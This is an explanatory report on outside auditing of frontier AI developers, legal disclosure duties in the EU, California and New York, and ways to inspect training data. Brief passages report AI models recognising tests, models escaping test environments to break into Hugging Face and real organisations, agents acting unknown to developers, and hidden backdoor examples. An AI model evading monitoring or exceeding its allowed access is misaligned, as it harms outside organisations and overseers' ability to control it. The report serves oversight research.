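| November, on automated research | A private report, 11 weeks of internal data and interviews | Redaction of any non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the most informative evidence |

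*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the October review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had almost nothing to redact from it because METR had not seen the underlying data. Anthropic had plenty to redact from the November review, whose subject was also more sensitive because a competitor would want to know how Anthropic speeds up its research. A report with few redactions may therefore mean that the company was open with the public or that the auditor saw very little.

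In March METR also assessed the five redactions in Anthropic's own report, which only someone with the full text can do. It asked what kind of material Anthropic had withheld, whether the stated reasons were right, whether the redactions struck a fair balance with the public's interest, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements. Anthropic had labelled four redactions as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. It judged that publishing any of the five passages would harm Anthropic somewhat without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk, although Anthropic could have released part of one with little harm to itself.

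The redactions did not greatly affect METR's two main disagreements with the report. METR thought Anthropic's tests for misalignment might be unreliable because the model could often recognise a test. METR also found very little evidence to set an upper limit on what the model could do on its own.

An assessment like this covers only what the company has visibly blacked out. METR did not judge whether Anthropic should have published the other material it shared privately. The automated-research section of the February report had no redactions for METR to assess, yet it relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that the public could not see.

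### Who pays, who sets the timing and who may publish

The funding of FrontierMath raised early concerns about the independence of outside evaluators. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI introduced in November 2024, when leading models could solve about 2% of them. Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark only after OpenAI announced in December that its o3 model had solved about 25%. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see most of them and their solutions. Epoch's contract had kept it from revealing the partnership earlier, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about it.

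Epoch said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. The released version of o3 solved about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. That model differed from the one OpenAI had tested and used less computing power, so the result is not good evidence that OpenAI cheated. But the public could not rule out cheating, and had not known there was a reason to ask about it.

METR accepts no payment from the companies it evaluates. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded by donations, though the companies have given it access to their models and let it use them for free, including for its own research. METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't need fees from developers. A developer could still end METR's access to its models, and METR can't do much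 to evaluate them without it.

Few other auditors could raise so much in donations, so most will probably need fees from the companies they audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors disclose all financial ties and that people wait before moving between auditors and AI companies. It also recommends standard terms, so that a company can't shop around for the most agreeable auditor. At present, developers choose their own auditors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that helps choose its board, can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports. It had not asked for one by September 2026, according to The Next Web.

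Companies also strongly influence timing, because an audit can't start until they share the material. Anthropic sent METR the sabotage report on 11 February, and METR published its review on 12 March, when Opus 4.6 had already been on sale for weeks. METR counted those weeks without a major incident as evidence that the model was safe, and wrote that it would otherwise have been less confident. An audit before release could not have used that evidence. The November review appeared nearly four months after the date of the models it covered.

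Publication rights were in dispute throughout the autumn. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* carries a later Reuters report, in which a person familiar with the talks described Anthropic as having become more open. On 15 October the company announced three tiers of access:

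1. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August report on these terms.
2. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which they may criticise in public.
3. Evaluators in the top tier have similar publication rights and roughly the same access as an employee. METR is the only one so far.

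Six METR staff now have Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal systems, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. The comparison fits the access METR has, but Anthropic offered that access voluntarily, while banks can't refuse examiners.

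Under the new terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings and can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. According to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, the November assessment was a separate project that had begun well before. Its terms let the company remove anything non-public. How much the new terms improve on that depends on how narrow the categories are. If one of them is information that could help competitors, it could cover much of what Anthropic removed in November.

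### The external auditor in the US accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document on the risks of frontier AI. It calls for four layers of control: technical controls on the models, an internal team that checks whether those controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The external auditor is to assess whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection systems work as intended.

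National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise it. The accord doesn't name the auditors or set detailed standards for what they must test. Kumari's *US AI accord* says the board committee receives the auditors' reports. This lets directors learn about problems that managers might prefer to keep quiet, but it doesn't make anything public.

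The companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December and agreed on dates. They will "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, and aim to have the board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027 (CNA, 2026). The announced milestones don't specify whether the auditor will see weights, training records or internal models, whether it can interview staff in private, or whether it may publish anything. A company could therefore meet the deadline by hiring a firm that tests its public models through an API and reports only to the board.

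Anthropic mentioned the accord when it announced METR's new access, but working with METR may not meet the December milestone as worded. The accord asks companies to partner with an auditor or evaluator, but the milestone is to hire one, and METR does not take payment.

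## Which test results and risk reports must go to regulators, and which to the public?

In the European Union, the regulator gets the full risk report on a frontier model and the public gets a summary at most. California requires developers to publish their risk reports but lets them redact parts, and the state doesn't automatically get the unredacted text. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's. Outside auditors such as METR work by invitation, whereas these governments have a legal right to the disclosures their laws require.

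### The EU: the full report goes to the regulator

The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with weapons of mass destruction or large cyberattacks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) details how a company can do this. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Most leading Western developers have signed and Meta has refused, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*.

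Signatories write a Model Report for each model the rules cover. It explains why the company considers the risks acceptable, describes the safeguards and their limits, and outlines how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months. It also covers discoveries that could change the risks more widely, such as a much more efficient architecture. Much of this would interest competitors. Anthropic removed information from METR's November review because it feared the information would help other developers.

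A developer must deliver the report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, by the time the model goes on the market. A developer acting in good faith can deliver it up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version at once. The developer must update the report when new evidence undermines its case that the model is safe. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

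The developer may redact the Office's copy only where national security law requires it, so it may not withhold anything merely because it is a trade secret. Article 78 of the Act requires the Office to keep what it receives confidential. *Recital 167*, an explanatory passage in the Act, lists trade secrets, intellectual property, and public and national security among the interests this confidentiality should protect. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes this as part of a general pattern in the Act, in which more sensitive information goes to fewer people.

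The public is entitled to much less than regulators. A developer that has signed the Code must publish a summary of its Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the developer is the first to judge whether it is necessary. The summary must describe the results and safeguards in general terms. The developer can leave out commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken its safeguards, and the Code doesn't require it to mark or explain these omissions.

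Signatories also report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where relevant, to national authorities. After learning that its model was involved, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

### California: published reports with marked redactions

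California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The law applies to developers that use more than $10^{26}$ calculations to train a model, according to the copy in the AGORA database (*California SB 53*, 2025). Its main duties apply to "large" developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, the risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. With each new model, the developer must also publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

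SB 53 lets a developer redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what it removed, and keep the unredacted text for five years. SB 53 doesn't require it to send that text to the state.

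These labels help readers, but only someone with the full text can check them, as METR did when it found a mislabelled redaction in Anthropic's sabotage report.

Under SB 53, the developer is the first to decide whether its own redactions are necessary. The main restraint is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. The EU can fine a company 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, that is $300 million.

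California's SB 53 keeps two kinds of report from the public. One is a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its models. The developer sends it to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choice. Only staff who need the information may see it. The other is a report of a "critical safety incident", due within 15 days of discovery. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Both are exempt from the state's public-records law, so journalists cannot obtain them by request. From 2027 the Office must publish an annual report with anonymised, combined information about incidents.

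The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers theft of weights or loss of control that leads to death or injury, and actual harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A model breaking into another company's computers without hurting anyone would usually not count, but the EU's Code requires developers to report a serious breach of that kind within five days.

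### New York: a shorter deadline for incidents

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the final version on 27 March 2026.

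The amendments brought the law much closer to SB 53. According to Morrison Foerster, the law now defines a large developer as one with over $500 million in annual revenue, whereas the earlier text used computing power. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. According to Davis Polk, developers must file disclosures with the state, publish detailed risk management documents and report safety incidents.

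New York still requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. Unlike California, New York also has a new office in its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act*, so details of what companies must hand over may change after January.

The Trump administration wants one federal AI law to replace separate state laws. California's SB 53 already lets the state accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own if the federal one is about as strict or stricter. That federal standard need not require any report to California, so the state might have to rely on the federal government to learn of an incident.

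The table compares the main documents. It leaves out auditors, who may see more under their own agreements with developers.

| Item | Who sees it in full | Who sees a redacted version or summary | Who sees nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: Model Report | AI Office | The public, if a summary is necessary | The public, if it isn't |
| EU: serious incident report | AI Office and relevant national authorities, apart from any redactions EU law requires | Nobody else | The public |
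| California: framework and transparency report | Only the developer, if it redacts anything | The state and the public | Nobody |
| California: assessment of risk from internal use | The developer | Office of Emergency Services | The public |
| California: incident report | Office of Emergency Services and any agency that receives it from the state | Readers of the combined annual report | Nobody, once that report is public |
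| New York: risk-management documents | Probably as in California | Probably as in California | Nobody |
| New York: incident report | The state | Depends on the state's reporting practice | Probably the public, at least at first |

### One dangerous finding under three laws

Suppose a developer's tests show that a new model gives expert-level help with making a biological weapon, well beyond what published sources offer. The developer adds filters, concludes that the remaining risk is acceptable and prepares to sell the model.

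In the EU, every signatory has to assess the risk of biological weapons, among others. The AI Office gets an unredacted Model Report, normally by release day, and can ask for a detailed description of the tests and their results. In the public summary, the company might say that it added safeguards and that the model reached a certain level of biological risk, but not which step of making a weapon the model helped with. That would be sensible, because the missing detail would mostly help an attacker. But if the company also left out how serious the finding was, readers might not know that anything was missing.

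In California, the developer must publish a summary of the assessment and its result by release day. It can redact the details to protect public safety, but it has to disclose that reason. Readers of even a heavily redacted report would therefore learn that the developer had found something dangerous enough to hide. The state sees the same redacted report as the public and has no automatic way to find out whether the filters work.

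New York's RAISE Act would impose no duty on the developer if it released the model in December 2026. From January 2027, the developer would have to publish its approach to such risks and file disclosures with the state. The 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents probably wouldn't apply to the test result, because the amendments aligned some key definitions with California's, under which an incident generally involves actual harm.

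If the developer decides not to sell the model and uses it only for its own research, California's law works better, because the state should receive a summary of the risk within about three months. The EU's deadline for a Model Report is tied to the model going on the market, so the AI Office might not get one. The office could still learn about the model from the developer's forecasts of when it will reach a higher level of risk, or by asking the developer the right question.

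The EU's rules work better than SB 53 when the developer discovers the problem after release. Signatories must update the Model Report within a reasonable time and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days of approving it. SB 53 requires a new transparency report only for a new or substantially modified model. A developer that leaves a reassuring report online after learning it is wrong might violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements, but the law sets no deadline for correcting the report.

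All three sets of rules would require a report if someone used the model in an attack that killed people, but that would be too late to prevent the attack. A better rule would make the finding itself trigger a report, and give the developer a short deadline to send it to the regulator, even if the model was not on sale. The public could get the conclusion at the same time, with the dangerous details visibly redacted.

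### What the first months of enforcement showed

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Amendments that took effect in July delayed the Act's rules for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment software, but Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that the Commission can already fine the makers of general-purpose models. The Commission can also demand documents, test models itself and require corrective measures (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026). In September, a Commission spokesman said it could restrict or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

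The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some requests asked how developers protect their models, use outside evaluators and monitor models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the Office. That number suggests that not all companies will publish without pressure, though it doesn't prove how many of them broke the law.

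Two sets of incidents have tested the reporting rules. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had broken into real organisations during cybersecurity tests. A configuration error had left Anthropic's supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

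Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the Office found the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient. The Office sent both companies more questions on 6 November. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said developers had filed incident reports but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. Even unredacted reports would omit such activity, because developers can only report what they have noticed.

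It is also unclear how far the Act covers these incidents. According to a New York Times article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. The Code covers a model's whole life, including development, but it can't extend the Act's scope. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings, possibly that month. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as failures to assess risk during internal research. Officially, the Commission had only asked for information and was still studying the answers.

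The public has less evidence about compliance for the documents that matter most. The AI Office keeps full Model Reports confidential, so outsiders cannot compare them with the published summaries. California's first combined report on incidents isn't due until 2027, and no developer has yet had to file anything under the RAISE Act. A published framework or transparency report proves that a developer met the duty to publish, but it is weak evidence that the redactions were necessary or the assessment was sound.

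### Who reads the reports

Giving a regulator every test result and risk report helps only if its staff can understand them. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's unit for the most powerful models had 36 staff just before its new powers began, though other counts range from about 35 to 40. Dagens PS reports that the whole Office employs around 145 people and that supervising these models alone will probably take more than 150. It also reports that EU salaries make it hard to compete with AI companies for staff. According to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, the unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025.

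METR spent 11 weeks on one section of one Anthropic risk report. About three dozen officials have to cover whole reports from every developer of such models, as well as updates and incidents. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* describes a panel of 60 independent experts who can help them, and the Office can hire or commission more. But for now the officials can probably examine only a few claims as closely as METR did.

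Several European organisations, including Pour Demain, argue in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU needs to be able to verify claims about, for example, computing power and test results (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). An unredacted report can still be wrong, so the Office needs to run some of the tests again or find someone who can.

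Under California's SB 53, developers send incident reports and summaries of internal risk to the Office of Emergency Services, an agency that usually responds to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. The law requires the office to review the incident reports but not the summaries. The office could therefore receive a summary that warns about an unreleased model, store it securely and comply with the law without anyone having studied it.

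Insiders can point out problems that officials miss. The AI Office runs an anonymous channel for staff and contractors of AI companies, who may know what a report left out. The Office also has a general complaints tool for the public, but Help Net Security notes that it excludes breaches of the rules for general-purpose models, so an outside researcher who suspects that a Model Report is misleading cannot use it.

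### Trade secrets and over-redaction

Companies worry that these laws will force them to reveal trade secrets. A legal commentary on Mondaq points out that a trade secret keeps its value only while it stays secret, and calls it a paradox that companies must now protect secrets and also meet new disclosure duties. The concern is reasonable for methods that a competitor could copy after reading one paragraph. It is a weaker objection to confidential reporting than to publication. Confidential reporting still carries some risk, because Article 78 can't guarantee the security of a regulator's computers, and an office that holds full reports from every leading developer is an attractive target for spies.

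Other critics think the law protects secrecy too well. One argument, in Oxford Law Blogs (2025), is that Article 78 holds regulators to a high and undefined standard of necessity, while a company can often block access merely by claiming confidentiality. The Code partly addresses this, because its signatories have agreed not to redact their reports for commercial reasons. The criticism is stronger for companies that haven't signed, and for the public, who cannot challenge deletions they don't know about.

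These disputes tend to overlook a developer's decisions about what "safe" means, which evidence is conclusive and when to stop testing. Martino Lena argues that companies don't have to disclose these as decisions, and proposes a public classification that would make them visible without telling companies how to decide. The Code already requires signatories to keep track of key decisions about risk and show them to the AI Office on request. Few of these decisions would reveal a valuable method or help an attacker, so developers could publish many of them with little risk. If a company disclosed that it stopped testing for biological risk after two weeks, for example, the public could judge much better how far to trust the result.

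## How can training data be inspected without being published?

Outsiders can learn about unpublished training data by reading a public summary, searching the data under court supervision, or testing whether the data a developer declares produced its model. Only a search can reliably show whether a developer used a particular article, and the New York Times had to sue OpenAI to search its data.

People want to inspect training data for different reasons. Copyright holders ask whether a developer copied their work, and private individuals ask whether it collected their photographs or posts. Evaluators need to know whether the data contains their test questions. Biosecurity officials want to know whether a model learned from data that could help someone design a more dangerous virus.

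xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has gone to court to keep its answers secret. It argues that training datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). A competitor with a list of xAI's sources could skip much of the work of finding and choosing them, but the list would also help anyone preparing a copyright claim.

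### Public summaries

The EU's AI Act requires a summary of training content from every provider of a general-purpose model, not only from the makers of the most advanced ones. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the summary should help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, to exercise their rights. Providers have to fill in a standard form, the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which asks for:

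- the types of data, the rough amount of each and the date of the latest collection
- the names of large public datasets, and whether the company also used licensed data, its customers' data or data generated by other models
- the names of its crawlers (programs that copy web pages), when they ran, and the 10% of web domains that supplied the most content, with a shorter list for small companies
- how the company respected websites' requests not to be copied, and how it removed illegal content.

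A completed form is a useful lead but weak evidence. If it lists nytimes.com, the New York Times knows that the company copied part of its site, but not which articles or how many. A photographer whose small website falls outside the top 10% learns nothing from it. The amounts are also vague, because the middle band for text runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens, so one dataset in it can be 10,000 times the size of another. Even so, some companies had not published a detailed summary when the AI Office wrote to them in August 2026.

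California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to generative AI systems released since January 2022. The law firm Goodwin (2026) explains that developers must post a high-level summary covering 12 kinds of information. These include the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed any of them, and whether they contain personal information or copyrighted material. Readers learn very little from a "yes" to the copyright question, since almost any large collection of web pages contains copyrighted text.

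xAI sued to overturn AB 2013 just before it took effect, and asked for the law to be suspended in the meantime. A federal judge refused in March 2026. He wrote that xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry made it hard to find that the company was likely to win, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI had run into the bundling problem, because it's hard to prove that a summary would reveal something valuable without describing the valuable thing. But courts can receive such details under seal, so this doesn't excuse much vagueness.

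The law firm Jones Walker stresses that the judge ruled only that xAI had not qualified for emergency relief, not that AB 2013 is constitutional. The case went to an appeals court, which was expected to rule by the end of 2026, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*. CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, says Anthropic and OpenAI are among the companies already working to comply. That suggests developers can accept publishing a high-level summary, though perhaps only because it reveals so little.

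### Searching the data under court order

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other news publishers brought similar cases. Before a US trial, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other, and the court can issue a protective order that limits who sees it. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025) shows how this works for training data. It covers data that Microsoft held from post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model answers. The publishers' lawyers and experts must follow these rules:

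- They name each visitor at least five business days ahead. Visitors show photo identification and sign a log every day.
- They search the data on a secured laptop in a secure room, without phones, cameras or storage devices.
- They may write down statistics, such as the number of matches, but may not copy any training data into their notes.
- Microsoft may watch them, but only from outside the room and only to make sure that nobody copies anything.
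- To take an extract away, they save it in a special folder with its file name and line numbers. Microsoft then has seven business days to hand it over or object, and the judge settles any dispute that remains.

Everything the inspectors see is for "attorneys' eyes only", which normally means that the publishers' lawyers and experts can read it but the publishers' own staff can't. The rules work well at preventing people from copying the data, since nobody can memorize millions of documents.

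OpenAI proposed a "sandbox" for inspecting its pretraining data, the much larger body of text that a model learns from first. The sandbox was a single room in San Francisco with laptops for searching. Austin (2024) reports that the lawyers and experts spent over 150 hours searching in November 2024, but that on 14 November OpenAI's engineers accidentally erased the search data on one of the two virtual machines. The News Plaintiffs (2026), in a motion for sanctions against OpenAI, also complain of nearly a dozen interruptions in the first week and of software that OpenAI would not install. After these problems, they spent three months negotiating searches that OpenAI would run itself.

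OpenAI told the court in September 2024 that it had no tools to search the data efficiently. The publishers say an OpenAI employee's testimony in April 2026 proved this false, because the company had already searched for their articles. OpenAI denies misrepresenting what it could search (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). The public can't easily judge who is right, because the published version of the motion blacks out the most important testimony.

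Despite these problems, the publishers got a far more precise answer than any public summary could give. According to OpenAI's court brief, as described by PPC Land, they are suing over more than 10.8 million works, and their experts concluded that OpenAI had used 6.3 million of them in training. OpenAI argues that there is no evidence it copied the other 4.5 million.

An inspection can show what a company copied, but not whether the copying was legal. OpenAI says training on the articles was "fair use", which US copyright law allows without permission. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reported in November that the judge would soon take up that question.

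Few copyright holders could afford to take a lawsuit this far. The New York Times has spent more than $28 million fighting AI companies in court, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (2026).

### The dispute over 20 million chats

The publishers also wanted to know how often ChatGPT repeats their articles to users. The evidence is in the private conversations of people who have nothing to do with the case.

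In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York ordered OpenAI to keep all the chat logs it would otherwise delete, including those users had asked it to delete. OpenAI (2025) objected that this threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of people. That October, the two sides agreed to end the ongoing duty in the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025).

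The publishers had asked for a sample of 120 million conversations but accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million as a first step. OpenAI removed identifying details from the sample, then refused to hand all of it over. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to produce the full sample, and a second judge upheld the order in January 2026. An AI tool had made over 19 billion redactions in the version that OpenAI delivered in December 2025, or about a thousand per conversation. Wang called the material "unusable". Differential privacy would not have helped either, because the publishers needed to compare the exact words of each answer with their articles.

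According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), OpenAI's expert found 24 cases of word-for-word copying in the 20 million conversations, or 1.2 per million. If the sample was random, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.8 and 1.8 per million, so such copying would be very rare.

The publishers dispute that the sample was random. OpenAI replaced over a million of the conversations originally selected because it had since deleted them, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. The publishers say this left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had looked up news on the web, the kind most likely to repeat an article. They have asked the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the sample. OpenAI denies breaking the preservation order.

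A sample of 20 million conversations is easily large enough, but it can still be biased if some kinds of conversation are more likely to be missing than others. The figure of 24 is therefore reasonable evidence that ChatGPT rarely repeats articles from memory, but weaker evidence about answers based on a web search. It isn't evidence of how many articles OpenAI used in training.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it installed a filter to block such copying, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). These logs could show what the models reproduced without the filter.

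### Testing whether the declared data produced the model

A search shows what is in the data that the developer provides. It can't show that the developer provided everything. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a way to test this, called Proof-of-Training-Data:

1. Before training, the developer takes a hash of every item of data, joins the hashes to a random number of its choice, and hashes the result. This gives a seed. A public formula turns the seed into the model's starting weights and the order in which it will use the data.
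2. During training, the developer saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals.
3. Afterwards, the developer gives the auditor the data, the training code and settings, and all the checkpoints.
4. The auditor recalculates the seed and confirms that the starting weights and the order match it.
5. For each stretch of training between two checkpoints, the auditor tests whether the model remembers a sample of the data it supposedly just used.
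6. The auditor looks for unusually large changes in the weights and repeats the training for any stretch that looks suspicious.

Without the seed, a developer could train a model on secret data, then choose starting weights and an order for some innocuous data that would lead to the same model. With the seed, changing one bit of one document changes the starting weights and the whole order, so the developer can't choose them to produce a particular model.

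The memory test uses the fact that a model predicts text slightly better just after training on it. Let $L(d, W)$ be the model's error in predicting document $d$ when its weights are $W$, and $\bar{L}(W)$ its average error on text held back from training. Memorization is then

$$\mathcal{M}(d,W)=\bar{L}(W)-L(d,W).$$

Suppose the average error on text held back from training is 3.0 at two successive checkpoints, while the error on one article falls from 3.0 to 2.8. The article's memorization (the average error minus the article's error) has risen from 0 to 0.2, which suggests that the model trained on it between the checkpoints. The error on a single article could fall by chance, so the auditor checks many. Sampling 1% of the data is enough, and the new tests then add about 1.3% to the computation used for training. Repeating any of the training takes further computation.

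Choi and colleagues tried to defeat the method using GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. In one attack, they joined the beginning of one training run to the end of another, as a developer might to hide the data used early in the second run. The weights jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no memory of the earlier data. They removed the jump by filling the gap with averages of the two sets of weights, but these invented checkpoints failed the memory test. The test also detected false claims to have used data that had been left out, even when the amount was small.

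Secretly added data is harder to find, because the auditor can't test whether the model has memorized undeclared documents. When Choi and colleagues added undeclared computer code amounting to 5% of the data in one stretch of training, the weights changed more than usual, and repeating that stretch exposed the difference. A smaller amount, added to only a few stretches, would escape detection. They acknowledge that their method can't yet detect copyright violations or a few planted examples that give a model a hidden weakness. One news article in ten trillion tokens of text is far too small an addition for the method to detect.

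The method also requires the data to exist before the developer fixes its order, so it can't be used for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task. Reinforcement learning is now a large part of how companies train frontier models. The largest model in the experiments had one billion parameters.

The auditor also sees the data, the weights and the code, so keeping them secret depends on the auditor. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated computer that both sides trust, and otherwise giving the auditor only hashes. The newer systems AFTUNE and ZkAudit protect more, but AFTUNE is designed for customers who supplied the data themselves, and ZkAudit is far too slow for large models.

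Proving that a developer did *not* use something is harder still, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists it as unsolved. An outsider can try a membership inference attack, which uses a model's answers to guess whether a document was in its training data. This needs no cooperation from the developer, but the model may have learned a famous paragraph from a quotation elsewhere rather than from the original document.

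### Data that is dangerous in itself

Copyright holders and evaluators want more people to see training data. For a small part of biology, the worry is that too many people already can. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose five Biosecurity Data Levels for newly created data:

| Level | What it covers | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | Anyone |
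| 1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Users whose access is logged and limited |
| 2 | How viruses with pandemic potential in animals cross between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Users with a verified identity |
| 3 | How easily viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment | Users with approval for a specific purpose |
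| 4 | Virus variants that are more dangerous than the natural strains, from families likely to cause human pandemics | Users who have passed screening beforehand |

Levels 3 and 4 would require a trusted research environment, a secure computer system where scientists run their code and can take out only results that have been checked. Medical researchers already use such systems to study patient records. Checking is harder when the result is an AI model, because a model trained on dangerous data may itself be dangerous. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore forbid scientists to take out the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data.

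Scientists would classify their own data before collecting it, using rules from a new, independent Pathogen Data Board. Local or regional committees would review these classifications, and the Board would handle the riskiest work. The proposal is less specific about who would approve each user, but it includes short, guaranteed deadlines and a neutral body to hear appeals. At the US National Institutes of Health, committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to decide, and scientists can rarely appeal. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes similar tiers for the finished AI tools, with criteria for legitimate users and ways to check that users meet them.

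Some evidence suggests that leaving data out of training weakens a model. The developers of ESM3, which designs proteins, left out viral proteins, and the model did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect complex organisms, and the model was poor at predicting how mutations affect human viruses. When some of Bloomfield's co-authors later fine-tuned Evo 2 on human viruses, it got better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity.

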